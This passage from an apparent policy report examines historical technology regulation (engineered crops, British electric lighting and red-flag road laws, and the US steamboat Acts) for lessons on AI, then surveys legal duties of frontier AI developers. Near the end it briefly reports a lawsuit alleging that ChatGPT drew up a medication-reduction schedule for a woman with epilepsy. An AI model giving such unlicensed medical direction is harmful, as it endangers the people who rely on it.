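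Most of the recorded harm has been to farmers and the environment. In 2000, maize that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, leading to a huge recall, though tests on people who reported allergic reactions did not implicate the maize. In 2006, traces of an unapproved experimental rice appeared in American supplies, and foreign buyers avoided American rice. Bayer, the company responsible, agreed in 2011 to pay growers $750 million. Ordinary lawsuits worked in this case, where the losses were large, easy to prove and traceable to a rich company.

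Herbicide-tolerant crops caused the broadest damage. Glyphosate-resistant weeds spread across American farmland, and companies responded with crops that also tolerated dicamba, an older herbicide that drifts easily. In 2017 dicamba injured an estimated 3.6 million acres of soya beans, mostly on farms whose plants could not tolerate it. APHIS had cleared the new crops because drifting herbicide is not a plant-pest risk. The EPA had approved the spraying, but courts later overturned its approvals twice.

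Europe largely avoided these problems, mainly because it grew so few of the crops. It also missed whatever benefits they would have brought, such as less insecticide spraying and easier weed control. Because Europe had almost nothing to regulate, its record is weak evidence of whether its reviews would have prevented the dicamba damage.

### How much of the difference came from the law

The law explains a good deal, but public opinion and trade probably explain more. The first large shipments of engineered soya beans reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. Many Europeans did not trust officials about food, and by 1999 large supermarkets were removing engineered ingredients from their own-brand products.

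In the United States, too, buyers have stopped products that the law allowed. Regulators cleared an insect-resistant potato in 1995, but Monsanto withdrew it in 2001 after McDonald's and other large customers rejected it. Monsanto also dropped a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, when foreign millers threatened to stop buying American wheat. The same regulatory trigger applied to soya beans, which were a great success.

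Europe's own approvals also suggest that an approval law lets politicians refuse engineered crops but doesn't make them want to. Under much the same process trigger, the EU has approved dozens of engineered crops for import, and its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of engineered soya every year. Livestock farmers needed the feed, while few politicians wanted to defend growing the crops at home.

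These causes cannot be fully separated because they affected each other. Hostile voters made European law stricter, and strict law may have convinced voters that there was something to fear. The law's effect is clearest for small companies and universities, which could not pay for a European application even for crops that might have sold.

### Judging the two triggers

For most of this period, Europe's trigger covered more plants than the American one. It applied to plants like the bluegrass from the start, while a company could avoid the American trigger by using DNA that didn't come from a plant pest. But neither trigger reliably identified dangerous plants. Inserting plant-pest DNA and using genetic engineering are both proxies for risk, as the amount of computing is in some AI laws. A proxy becomes less useful when developers find another way to get the same result.

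The American rules also did badly on stringency. APHIS considered only pest risks and had to stop regulating a plant once it was satisfied, even if the way farmers used the plant later made it more harmful. The European assessment was broader, but it demanded nearly as much for a trivial change as for a drastic one. The 2026 law should improve this by linking scrutiny to the plant's changes and traits. Its limit of 20 nucleotides is still a rough guess at what matters, because changing one nucleotide can alter a plant profoundly, while a long deletion may do nothing.

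Both systems rely on developers to tell the truth. APHIS based its decision on Scotts's description of its grass, and European inspectors often cannot detect an undeclared edit. The costs were much higher in Europe, though the salmon case shows that an old American statute could be just as burdensome as a new European one.

Since the 1990s, Canada has reviewed plants with novel traits that could affect the environment, regardless of how breeders produced them, so even a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop may need approval. This is closer to a true product trigger than anything in the American rules. But breeders have to judge whether a trait is novel, which is less certain than knowing whether they used *Agrobacterium*, and the rule can burden ordinary breeding that most countries leave alone.

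A legislature that cannot define the danger well enough to use it as the trigger must choose a proxy, but it can at least require someone to check whether the proxy still works. The EU's new law requires the Commission to evaluate the law's effects a few years after it begins to apply and to propose changes if necessary. The American trigger had no scheduled review, and APHIS was still using it in late 2026 after trying for more than twenty years to replace it.

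## When should new rules be written? British electric light and road vehicles

A government that knows what should trigger its rules must also decide when to write them. Victorian Britain wrote rules early for two technologies. Parliament passed its first general statute on mechanically powered road vehicles in 1861, about 25 years before the petrol car, and its first on electric lighting in 1882, when hardly any homes had it.

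Both statutes have become standard warnings against regulating too soon. They did harm, but the extent is harder to measure than these warnings imply. Parliament also had good reason to act early on electricity, because the country was still dealing with the consequences of its late action on gas and water.

### The bargain of 1882

An electric company needed legal authority to lay cables under public streets. Until 1882 it had to obtain a private Act of Parliament, which could cost £10,000 or £20,000, according to Lord Sudeley in a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard. The Electric Lighting Act 1882 let the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, grant two cheaper kinds of permission. A licence lasted up to seven years and required the local authority's consent. A provisional order lasted longer and did not need local consent, but Parliament had to confirm it.

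In return, Section 27 gave local authorities a right to buy. Twenty-one years after a company got its order, and every seven years after that, the local authority could force it to sell. The price was the market value of its land, buildings and equipment. It included nothing for future profits or for goodwill, such as the customers a company had spent two decades persuading to give up gas. The authority could also decline to buy, so the owners would bear the loss if the business failed. Gordon, in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, summed up the terms as "heads they win, tails you lose". He worked in electricity supply and was writing for a book of essays against socialism, but his description is fair.

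Ministers wanted to avoid repeating the mistake Parliament had made with gas and water companies. It had given them lasting powers in the belief that competition would hold down their prices, but the competition never came. Lord Salisbury, prime minister by 1888, called these "exceedingly bad bargains" in a debate recorded in Hansard. An earlier plan to buy out London's water companies had met such hostility that people blamed it for wrecking a government. Salisbury said ministers would now be glad to revive it.

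The 21-year period came from the Tramways Act of 1870, which gave local authorities a similar right to buy. Gordon thought the comparison was poor. A tramway had its street to itself and could attract passengers at once, while an electric company had to compete with gas, often from the local authority's own gasworks. The 1870 Act also did not let local authorities run trams for profit, so a company that had to sell its track might well lease it back.

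Nobody had a firm basis for the number of years. The bill began with seven years, a Commons committee changed this to 15, and the Lords raised it to 21. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge, accepted the last increase because the technology had advanced while Parliament was debating the bill. According to Hansard, he said the committee had imagined small experiments with a street or a few houses. A few months later, companies were planning to spend hundreds of thousands of pounds.

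Lord Kimberley, defending the bill for the government, called it "a mere experiment" and said that Parliament could change it later. Salisbury, then in opposition, answered that the companies would take all the risks and the public all the profits. He added that everyone knew how hard it was to get anything through Parliament, which then took six years to change the Act.

### Powers that nobody used

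Hansard records that in February 1888 the president of the Board of Trade told the Commons that companies had received 59 provisional orders and five licences since 1882, and local authorities 15 orders and two licences. He knew of no case in which anyone was using the powers they granted.

Lord Thurlow quoted the figures in the Lords on March 5, when he asked the House to amend the Act. He said the United States had 120 electric light companies paying dividends of 6 to 14 percent. Another peer called the Act "really obsolete". He said an electrician in 1882 would have hesitated to light a place a mile away, but would now undertake to supply houses 30 miles off.

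He was describing what electricians would promise, and nobody in Britain was yet supplying homes at that distance. But longer distances undermined the Act's design. Section 27 let each local authority buy the part of a company's system within its boundaries. That made sense for a small station serving a few streets, but a company that served ten towns from one large station could have faced ten buyers, with only an allowance for the loss from splitting up the system.

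The purchase terms also discouraged growth, as the physicist Lord Rayleigh had explained to the Lords in 1886, according to Hansard. An electric company would start small and raise more money as it gained customers, but each new investment would have fewer years left to pay for itself. Suppose a company spends £10,000 on equipment that will be worth £2,000 when the local authority buys it. Ignoring interest, the company has to recover £8,000 from its customers. That comes to about £380 a year if it buys the equipment at the start of the 21 years, but over £1,300 a year if it buys with six years left. The company would probably stop expanding when the town wanted more light.

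The Electric Lighting Act 1888 extended the period to 42 years. In the example, this would halve the annual cost of equipment bought at the start, but a company near the end of its term would face the same problem. The Act also required arbitrators to consider that the equipment was ready to work. It still excluded goodwill, which Thurlow had offered to drop from his bill because it had caused opposition. Provisional orders required local consent unless the Board of Trade waived it.

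Gordon reports that about two years later, companies and others applied for more than a hundred orders in one session, and that the Board granted none without the local authority's written consent. In Barrow-in-Furness, the corporation owned the gasworks and objected that nobody in the town wanted electric light. The company had canvassed residents and found enough customers, but the Board refused the order.

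### Was it the Act or the crash?

Peers in 1888 mostly blamed the Act for Britain's slow start. Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025) attributes it mainly to a stock market crash. Thirty-nine electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the British public in 1882, far more than Edison had raised in the United States. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights to an American lighting system, and to companies that had bought local rights from it.

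In August the directors of Anglo-American Brush took the cash from those local companies and paid it out as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they revealed undisclosed bank loans and demanded more money from shareholders. The share price collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the local companies had gone into liquidation. Kennedy and Delargy give these totals for money raised by electrical companies:

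| Year | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| 1882 | £2,157,000 |
| 1883 | £171,000 |
| 1884 | £192,000 |
| 1885 | £152,000 |
| 1886 | £91,000 |
| 1887 | £635,000 |
| 1888 | £745,000 |

The fall after 1882 doesn't show whether the Act or the crash was the cause, because the Act became law in the same month that the directors paid their dividend. Equipment makers provide better evidence that the crash was the cause, since they could not raise money either, even though Section 27 did not apply to them. Maxim-Weston, for example, sought £24,300 in 1883 and got £6,075. But these firms needed electricity suppliers as customers, so the Act may have hurt them indirectly.

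The recovery, however, suggests that the Act did hold back investment. Most of the money raised in 1887 went to new supply companies, which expected Parliament to relax the Act, and Kennedy and Delargy accept that many had been waiting for this. It seems that the crash caused the sudden stop and the Act helped prolong it. Rayleigh took a similar view in 1886. He did not entirely regret that the Act had cooled the speculation of 1882, but he believed it had done great harm over the previous two years.

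Kennedy and Delargy also found that bold companies could avoid the Act by running their wires over the roofs, because local authorities' power over electric companies came from their control of the streets. Robert Hammond's installations led to public supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton in 1882 without official permission. A Liverpool company started the same way in 1883, and the city bought it for £405,000 in 1896, giving shareholders a return of 9.3 percent a year.

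Kennedy and Delargy conclude that investors' fears of compulsory purchase were "badly misguided". They examined 17 companies that local authorities bought before the First World War. The 14 that were at least minimally competent earned an average of 11.1 percent a year, and only one of the 17 sales was compulsory.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because 12 of the 17 companies were founded after Parliament relaxed the terms. A company granted an order in 1889 under the 42-year rule would not normally have faced compulsory purchase until 1931, so it is unsurprising that few authorities had used the power by 1914. The figures also leave out anyone who invested elsewhere because of Section 27.

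Their argument about local control is more convincing. The Act assumed that each local authority would eventually run its own supply, and many did. This kept systems within municipal boundaries, even though engineers were learning to serve whole regions cheaply from large stations. Newcastle avoided this because of an unusual alliance of local industrialists and engineers. Elsewhere, electricity stayed expensive and was used mostly to light buildings. Britain did not begin to create a national grid until the 1920s.

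Kennedy and Delargy praise the United States and Germany for leaving regulation to local authorities, which allowed more experiments, so local power alone can't have been the problem. In Britain, though, the local authority was often the electric lighting company's regulator, its future buyer and the owner of the rival gasworks.

### Heavy engines and a red flag

The road vehicles of the 1860s were mostly steam traction engines, some weighing 12 to 14 tons. The Locomotives Act 1861 limited them to ten miles an hour on open roads and five in towns. The Locomotives Act 1865 cut the limits to four and two. It also required at least three people to attend each engine, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

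Road engines were a real danger. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, cites an 1865 debate in which MPs spoke of fatal accidents and of engines nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads. But MPs were plainly guessing at the details. They variously proposed that the walker should be at least 100 yards ahead of the engine, at most 100 yards ahead, or immediately in front of it. One MP thought ten miles an hour would be better in London than two, because slow engines would block traffic.

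The drafters' more serious mistake was to cover every vehicle moved by steam or "any other than Animal Power". According to Hansard, Lord Harris told the Lords in April 1896 that courts had applied the law even to a powered tricycle. The tricycle needed three attendants, like any traction engine, and its rider would have had to follow a man on foot.

Parliament relaxed the rule slightly in 1878. In England the walker now had to be only 20 yards ahead, and the new wording did not mention a flag. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) explains that local authorities could decide whether to require one. It also describes a Benz agent who annoyed the police by having his son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil. Even ministers seem to have been confused. Hansard records that Harris spoke in 1896 of a man with a flag 40 yards ahead, while his colleague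 Henry Chaplin said 20 yards but still mentioned a man waving a red flag.

The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from these rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. The weight limit had been two tons in the first version of the bill and four in a later one. Harris admitted that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark", since Britain had no experience of light vehicles. This was partly because the old law had made them almost useless. The Act did not exempt heavy engines, and Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a legal guide from 1916, still lists the limits of four and two miles an hour.

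### How much did Britain lose?

In the popular account, the red flag rule set British car making back thirty years and lost Britain its lead in the industry. Lindsey repeats this as a common view but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the article's scope.

The record supports a delay closer to ten years than thirty. Until 1896 nobody could lawfully drive a car in Britain at a useful speed, which left British manufacturers with almost no home market. Chaplin told the Commons that Britain was well behind other countries and that foreigners held the main patents, though he was promoting a bill at the time. But Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886, so for the first two-thirds of the years from 1865 to 1896 there was no petrol car to hold back. The delay does not seem to have done permanent harm. By 1913, on the usual estimates, British factories were making about 34,000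 vehicles a year, fewer than in France but more than in Germany.

The Acts may have done more harm to steam. Lord Clifden recalled in 1896 that he had seen many experiments with light road engines thirty or forty years before, and had once ridden in one. The 1865 limits left little reason to continue such experiments. No one can say whether light steam carriages would have become practical.

### Numbers, terms and reviews

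The specific numbers in these laws aged worst. The legislators of 1865 chose four miles an hour with heavy engines in mind, and the limit stayed the same for vehicles that were lighter and easier to stop. Under later laws, the parties to an electric lighting order could agree on a period shorter than 21 years, and officials could set a speed limit below 14 miles an hour, as vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* shows, but raising either number took another Act. Anthony Mundella, a former president of the Board of Trade, urged the Commons in 1896 to leave such details "elastic" and blamed excessive legislation for Britain's slow progress with electricity and the telephone.

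The safety powers in the 1882 Act caused much less trouble than its purchase terms. Investors objected mainly to the purchase terms, which did nothing to make electricity safer. The Board of Trade could write new safety rules as it learned more, and even Gordon thought the burden reasonable. Thurlow praised the Act for guarding against dangers that became apparent only later.

Neither law had a proper scheduled review. Kimberley promised that Parliament could amend the Electric Lighting Act, but gave no date. Chamberlain agreed in 1884 that the terms needed changing, and three amending bills reached the Lords in 1886, but an election and the dispute over Irish self-government pushed them aside.

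The Locomotives on Roads Act did have an expiry date. According to Hansard, an MP asked in July 1867 whether the government would renew the Act, which was due to lapse that year. Parliament kept renewing it, apparently through the annual bills that renewed many expiring laws together, and Hansard's index still lists the Act in debates on these renewals in 1922. An expiry date does little if legislators can renew a law without reviewing how it has worked. The American law on nuclear accidents was better in this respect because it also required the regulator to report on whether the law should be changed.

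### The cost of waiting

David Collingridge, a British academic, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing its course is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

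By 1888, Britain had experience of making rules both too late and very early. Parliament had waited too long with gas and water, and Salisbury doubted that the country would ever escape its promises to the water companies. Parliament passed rules for electricity before anyone knew how large a power station would be or how far it could supply power. A peer who had defended the 1882 Act argued six years later that it was still much safer to be too strict than too generous.

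He was right about the law itself. Parliament could lengthen a company's term and the company would welcome it, but shortening one would have meant breaking a promise or paying compensation. But changing the Act did not make up for the lost years, because the engineers and factories that might have developed in the 1880s did not appear when it changed.

An early regime can also create entrenched interests. Local authorities fought the amending bills of 1886, and in 1888 they gained a say over new orders. Companies defended Section 230 in much the same way once they had grown rich under it.

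The mistake of 1882 had more to do with the terms of the law than with its timing, since better terms were available. Rayleigh's bill would have put electricity under the rules that already governed gas, with a sliding scale that let a company pay higher dividends only if it cut its prices. Another peer pointed to India, where the government could buy a railway at its average share price over the previous seven years. Either arrangement would have given the public some protection against monopoly while leaving investors a reason to build.

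### How the early rules did on the four tests

The Electric Lighting Act was too narrow. It did not cover companies that ran their wires over roofs, and in 1888 peers complained that cables were crossing people's houses without their consent. The Locomotives Acts were too broad, covering almost anything with an engine, including vehicles that posed little of the danger Parliament had in mind.

The strictness of the road rules was a problem because they could not loosen as vehicles became safer. A duty of reasonable care would have adjusted, as it did when American judges applied it to electric wires, but it might have done little to protect narrow roads and weak bridges from a ten-ton engine. Vagueness would also have caused problems, as Congress found with steamboats.

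Both regimes were fairly easy to enforce. A constable could see whether someone was walking in front of an engine, and the authorities' right to buy an electric company discouraged investors without having to be used. Because people could not easily ignore the rules, mistakes in them did more damage.

The Acts' worst failing was their economic cost. The crash explains part of the lost investment in electricity, but municipal control kept power expensive for decades. For cars, the best-supported claim is that Britain lost about ten years of a home market. The road rules probably prevented some accidents, but there is no reliable count to weigh against that loss.

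## Who will enforce and revise new rules? American steamboats

Britain's early road rules were easy to enforce, but nobody could tell by looking whether a steamboat's boiler would hold, so steamboat safety laws depended on the quality of their inspectors. Congress passed three of these laws, in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The biggest changes between them were in who inspected the boats, who paid the inspectors and who could revise the standard.

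### Why lawsuits had not stopped the explosions

Steamboat owners, like other carriers, already owed their passengers great care. In *Stokes v. Saltonstall* (1839), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the overturning of a stagecoach was prima facie evidence of the driver's carelessness, so the passenger would win unless the owner rebutted that evidence.

A burst boiler was harder to explain than an overturned coach. It might be in pieces or at the bottom of a river, the engineer might be dead, and the surviving crew had good reason to defend themselves. In a Louisiana case, *Porée v. Cannon*, engineers had to infer from fragments of the boilers that the water had run too low. Experts also disagreed about why boilers burst in general. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen, which exploded.

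The federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study why steamboat boilers exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers tested boilers, blew some up in a quarry and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it.

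Even good evidence might not have helped a victim's family. In Ohio, for example, relatives could not sue over a death until an 1851 statute allowed it. Many owners also couldn't afford to pay damages, and Langlois and colleagues report that few people sued.

Several states tried inspecting steamboats, starting with Alabama in 1826. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, their laws applied only to travel within each state and achieved very little. Electricity regulators had the same problem a century later, when power began to cross state lines.

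### The Act of 1838

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded as it left Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster pushed the House to act. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July.

The Act required every steamboat's hull to be inspected once a year and its boilers every six months. When an owner asked, the local federal judge appointed an inspector who was "skilled and competent" and had no stake in making steam engines. The inspector certified whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", and the owner paid him $5.

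The Act did not define those words or require any test. Two inspectors could look at the same boiler and disagree in good faith, and neither could learn much without putting it under pressure. The fee made this worse because an inspector who failed a boat risked losing the owner's future business. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent.

### An explosion as evidence of negligence

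Section 13 of the Act was a better idea. It made an explosion "full prima facie evidence" of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Congress kept the old duty of care but shifted the burden of proof, an approach lawmakers have since proposed for AI.

Ohio's highest court applied Section 13 in *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co.*, a case about a ship's cook who died in an explosion. The trial judge had told the jury that the cook's side had to produce the stronger evidence. The higher court ordered a new trial because, under Section 13, the cook's side would win even if the evidence was evenly balanced.

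The presumption also kept an owner from relying too heavily on an inspection certificate. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Steamboat New World et al. v. King* (1853), a former waiter named King was travelling free from Sacramento to San Francisco when a boiler flue burst and scalded him. A federal inspector had approved the boat for 35 pounds of steam pressure per square inch, and the owners said the pressure was only 23 pounds. But the boat was racing another for passengers at the next stop, and a witness had seen the engineer run to the window ten or fifteen times to look at the other boat. The Court held that the crew's testimony did not outweigh the presumption, and King kept his award of $2,500.

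Section 13 did nothing for victims of a fire or collision, since it covered only escaping steam.

Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed the presumption of negligence in 1852, but the Act of that year does not repeal it. Congress repealed it in 1871. By then the idea had become established in ordinary law, and in *Dunlap v. Steamboat Reliance, etc.* (1880), a federal court in Georgia still presumed negligence from an explosion.

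### The Henry Clay

On July 28, 1852, the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat. It was carrying about 500 people and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died.

Carrying two lifeboats for 500 people did not breach the 1838 Act, because the Act required no lifeboats on the Hudson. It set a minimum number of lifeboats, and required a fire engine and hose, only for steamers at sea or on certain lakes. Even if its wording was clear, this part of the law failed because it did not cover the river.

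Prosecutors could still use another section of the Act, which made it manslaughter for anyone working on a steamboat to cause a death through negligence. In *United States v. Collyer et al*, a federal court held that prosecutors did not have to list each careless act in the indictment, but the jury acquitted the defendants.

### The Act of 1852

Thirty-three days after the fire, Congress passed the U.S. Congress's amending Act of August 30, 1852. It went into far more detail than the first Act:

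- Inspectors had to fill each passenger boat's boilers with cold water every year and pump it to one and a half times the working pressure.
- The maximum working pressure was 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron plates. Inspectors rated other boilers by their strength compared with this one.
- Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron.
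- Pilots and engineers needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke.
- Boats had to carry a life preserver or float for every passenger, and river steamers now needed lifeboats too.

Congress also changed the inspectors' incentives. Each listed port had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers, with salaries from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York. Owners still paid for inspections, but the money went to a customs officer, and an inspector who took any other fee lost his job. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local ones and heard appeals.

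The Act even included a form of strict liability. If a pilot or engineer on a river steamer warned that continuing was unsafe and the captain went on anyway, the captain and owners had to pay for any resulting injury to passengers, and "no degree of care or diligence" would excuse them.

Ordinary lawsuits continued alongside the new rules. In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, the court treated an inspector's certificate as evidence that other experts could contradict. Congress later chose much the same arrangement for car safety.

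### Deaths before and after

The standard history is John Burke's article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), which describes an unregulated system that failed until Congress stepped in. Langlois and colleagues wrote in reply. They estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, and calculated explosions and deaths per person-mile, meaning one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Multiplying their yearly rates by their mileage gives these totals:

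| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | None until late 1838 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | Act of 1838 | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | Act of 1852 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate fell by about 70 percent after the second Act, but it had also fallen after the first, which nearly everyone regarded as a failure. To separate the effects of the laws from other improvements, Langlois and colleagues allowed for a steady trend over time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found a large effect from the 1852 Act and none from the 1838 Act. Based on their figures, about 130 explosions would have occurred from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued, compared with the actual 47. The gap had narrowed by 1860, with about ten explosions expected under the earlier pattern and six recorded.

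They conclude that boats were already getting steadily safer. This conclusion describes the whole period better than the 1840s. Explosions per person-mile were only about 14 percent lower in 1845–1852 than in 1839–1844, and deaths per person-mile were about 30 percent higher.

Better equipment could still explain part of the fall after 1852. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that supplied the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning while the water level dropped. In the years just before the Act, many owners had installed a separate pump that kept working at the dock.

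The counts are also uncertain. US Deadly Events' *Steamboat St. James Boiler Explosion/Fire, Lake Pontchartrain, LA* lists sources that put the deaths from one explosion in July 1852 at about 21 to 35, but its own estimate is 38 to 40. Encyclopedia.com's *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. The figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths in all of 1852. They cover only the western rivers, but that may not explain such a large gap.

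People at the time also disagreed about the law's effect. A correspondent in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, compared with more than 500 in the same months of 1852. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* replied, in effect, that accidents were still happening and that everything depended on the inspectors. The 1852 Act very probably prevented many explosions, but the evidence does not show exactly how many lives it saved.

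### The Sultana

On April 27, 1865, the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was carrying well over 2,000 people, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, although it was certified to carry only 376. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,200 to more than 1,700.

The 1852 Act already prohibited much of what went wrong. It banned boilers made unsafe by poor workmanship and required engineers to report serious damage to the inspectors. But the captain was in a hurry to collect the soldiers, whose fares the army was paying, and had a leaking boiler patched at Vicksburg, which was not on the Act's list of ports with inspectors.

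The penalty for overloading was also weak. An owner who carried too many passengers had to forfeit their fares plus $10 each, but only if somebody sued. Nobody at the dock had both the authority and the will to stop the boat, and army officers had put most of the passengers aboard. The army court-martialled one of these officers, then overturned his conviction.

### The Act of 1871

Congress made smaller changes in 1866 and replaced the whole system in February 1871 with the *Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. The local inspectors stayed, but they now answered to a supervising inspector-general in the Treasury. The supervising inspectors met in Washington every January to review one another's work and correct mistakes. The Act doubled their pay to $3,000 a year and barred anyone with a financial interest in a steamboat or in patented safety equipment from becoming an inspector.

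The supervising inspectors' rules had "the force of law" once the Treasury secretary approved them. In 1852 Congress had let the inspectors write rules for boats passing each other and for their own procedures, but had set most equipment requirements itself. Now the inspectors could decide, for example, what kind of lifeboats a ship needed without waiting for another Act.

Congress kept the old limit of 110 pounds for existing types of boiler, but for new ones it used a formula under which the pressure could not strain the plates beyond one-sixth of the force that would break them. For a boiler of the standard size, plates that broke at 60,000 pounds per square inch would allow about 119 pounds of pressure, and plates a fifth stronger would allow about 143. Builders could raise the pressure by using better metal, without asking Congress to change a number. British electric companies and early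 motorists had no similar option under their rules.

The Act also extended inspection to tugs, ferries and freight boats. It required a passenger limit for every passenger steamer except ferries, whereas the 1852 Act had limited passenger numbers only on long voyages. An inspector whose fraud or misconduct caused a death could now go to prison for manslaughter.

### Precision, expertise or central authority

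The largest measured improvement came after 1852, when Congress introduced precise tests and better-qualified inspectors at the same time. Langlois and colleagues give particular credit to the water-pressure test. This is plausible because the test gives much the same result whoever performs it. But it still depended on honest inspectors, and the new salaries probably helped. The 1838 Act had also called for skilled inspectors, but the way they were paid discouraged them from using their skill.

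There is less evidence for central authority. Langlois and colleagues' figures stop in 1860, so they cannot show what the 1871 Act achieved. The argument relies heavily on the Sultana, and a stronger inspection service might not have stopped the army from overloading a boat at the end of the Civil War. Failures also continued under central authority. In 1904 the General Slocum burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people, weeks after a federal inspector had passed its rotten life preservers and fire hose.

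A central office can also spread a mistake. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how, after 1852, the Treasury introduced a patented safety device that working engineers opposed and that apparently did not work well. Central authority may have helped mainly because officials could change the rules, including their own bad ones, faster than Congress could.

### Did each reform need a disaster?

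Each Act followed a disaster, but explosions were so common that a law passed at almost any time would have followed one. There were 16 on the western rivers in 1852 alone. The Senate had passed its 1838 bill before the Moselle exploded, and the 1871 Act came six years after the Sultana explosion.

Disasters alone were not enough to bring about regulation. An explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, but the bill it prompted did not pass the House. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people in 1830, Congress got a scientific study but rejected a safety bill two years later. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles, including opposition from owners, disagreement about what caused explosions and doubts about whether Congress had the power to act. In Britain, boiler explosions on land also killed many people and led to official inquiries, but Bartrip's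 *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) finds that they never produced a system of regular state inspection.

Disasters seem to have affected the timing of laws more than their content. The House moved faster after the Moselle disaster, but the law it passed did not require a pressure test. By 1852 Congress had better evidence to work from, partly because in 1849 the patent commissioner had circulated 10,000 copies of a report containing the Franklin Institute's findings.

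### What a drafter should settle

The rules' coverage improved unevenly. The 1852 Act was stricter than the first but left out ferries, tugs and boats without passengers, which stayed exempt until 1871. The standards tightened more clearly, as Congress replaced inspectors' opinions with a fixed test and then with rules that officials could update. Enforcement was the weakest part throughout. The burden on the industry appears modest, since person-miles on the western rivers grew by more than a third between 1852 and 1860, though traffic might have grown faster without the rules. Some western owners had even asked for government-paid inspectors and licensed engineers.

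The three Acts answered a drafter's main questions differently:

| Question | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Anyone suitable whom a judge appoints | Local inspectors under nine supervisors | Local inspectors under a national head |
| Who pays them? | The owner, for each inspection | The Treasury, by salary | The Treasury, by salary |
| Who may change the standard? | Congress, though each inspector applied his own | Mostly Congress | Congress, or the supervisors with Treasury approval |
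| How soon? | Fourteen years passed before a major revision | Nineteen years passed | The supervisors met every year |

The 1852 Act required the Treasury secretary to collect evidence from people who worked with steamboats and recommend further laws to Congress. This went further than the British electricity law, but the Act set no deadline for Congress to respond.

Slow revision may have caused many deaths. If the death rate of 1853–1860 had applied from 1839 to 1852, about 1,100 fewer people would have died in explosions on the western rivers. Congress could not have saved all of them, because some of the later equipment did not exist in 1838. But the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments before Congress passed the first Act, and a pressure test needed little more than a pump and a gauge.

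## What existing duties require of frontier AI developers

Steamboat owners owed their passengers great care long before Congress required boiler tests. Frontier AI developers likewise already owe duties that courts and legislatures developed for other purposes. By late 2026, people were using those duties to sue them over suicides, a mass shooting, a hacked company and the risk that AI could destroy civilisation.

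### The duties already in force

Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. A developer must take reasonable care not to injure people whom its work foreseeably puts at risk. Since *MacPherson*, that duty has extended beyond customers.

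Nobody has yet worked out in detail what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. It presumably includes testing a model for dangerous behaviour, adding safeguards, monitoring what the model does and protecting its weights from theft.

Under products liability, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness. But it applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

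Consumer protection law bars businesses from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. State attorneys general can enforce it without finding an injured client, as they did against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing press reports, notes that in September the FTC confirmed an investigation into several AI companies, and in October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

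Many narrower laws also apply. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, mentions those on lending, housing, price-fixing, securities and identity theft. Lawyers are also invoking others. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication.

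### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

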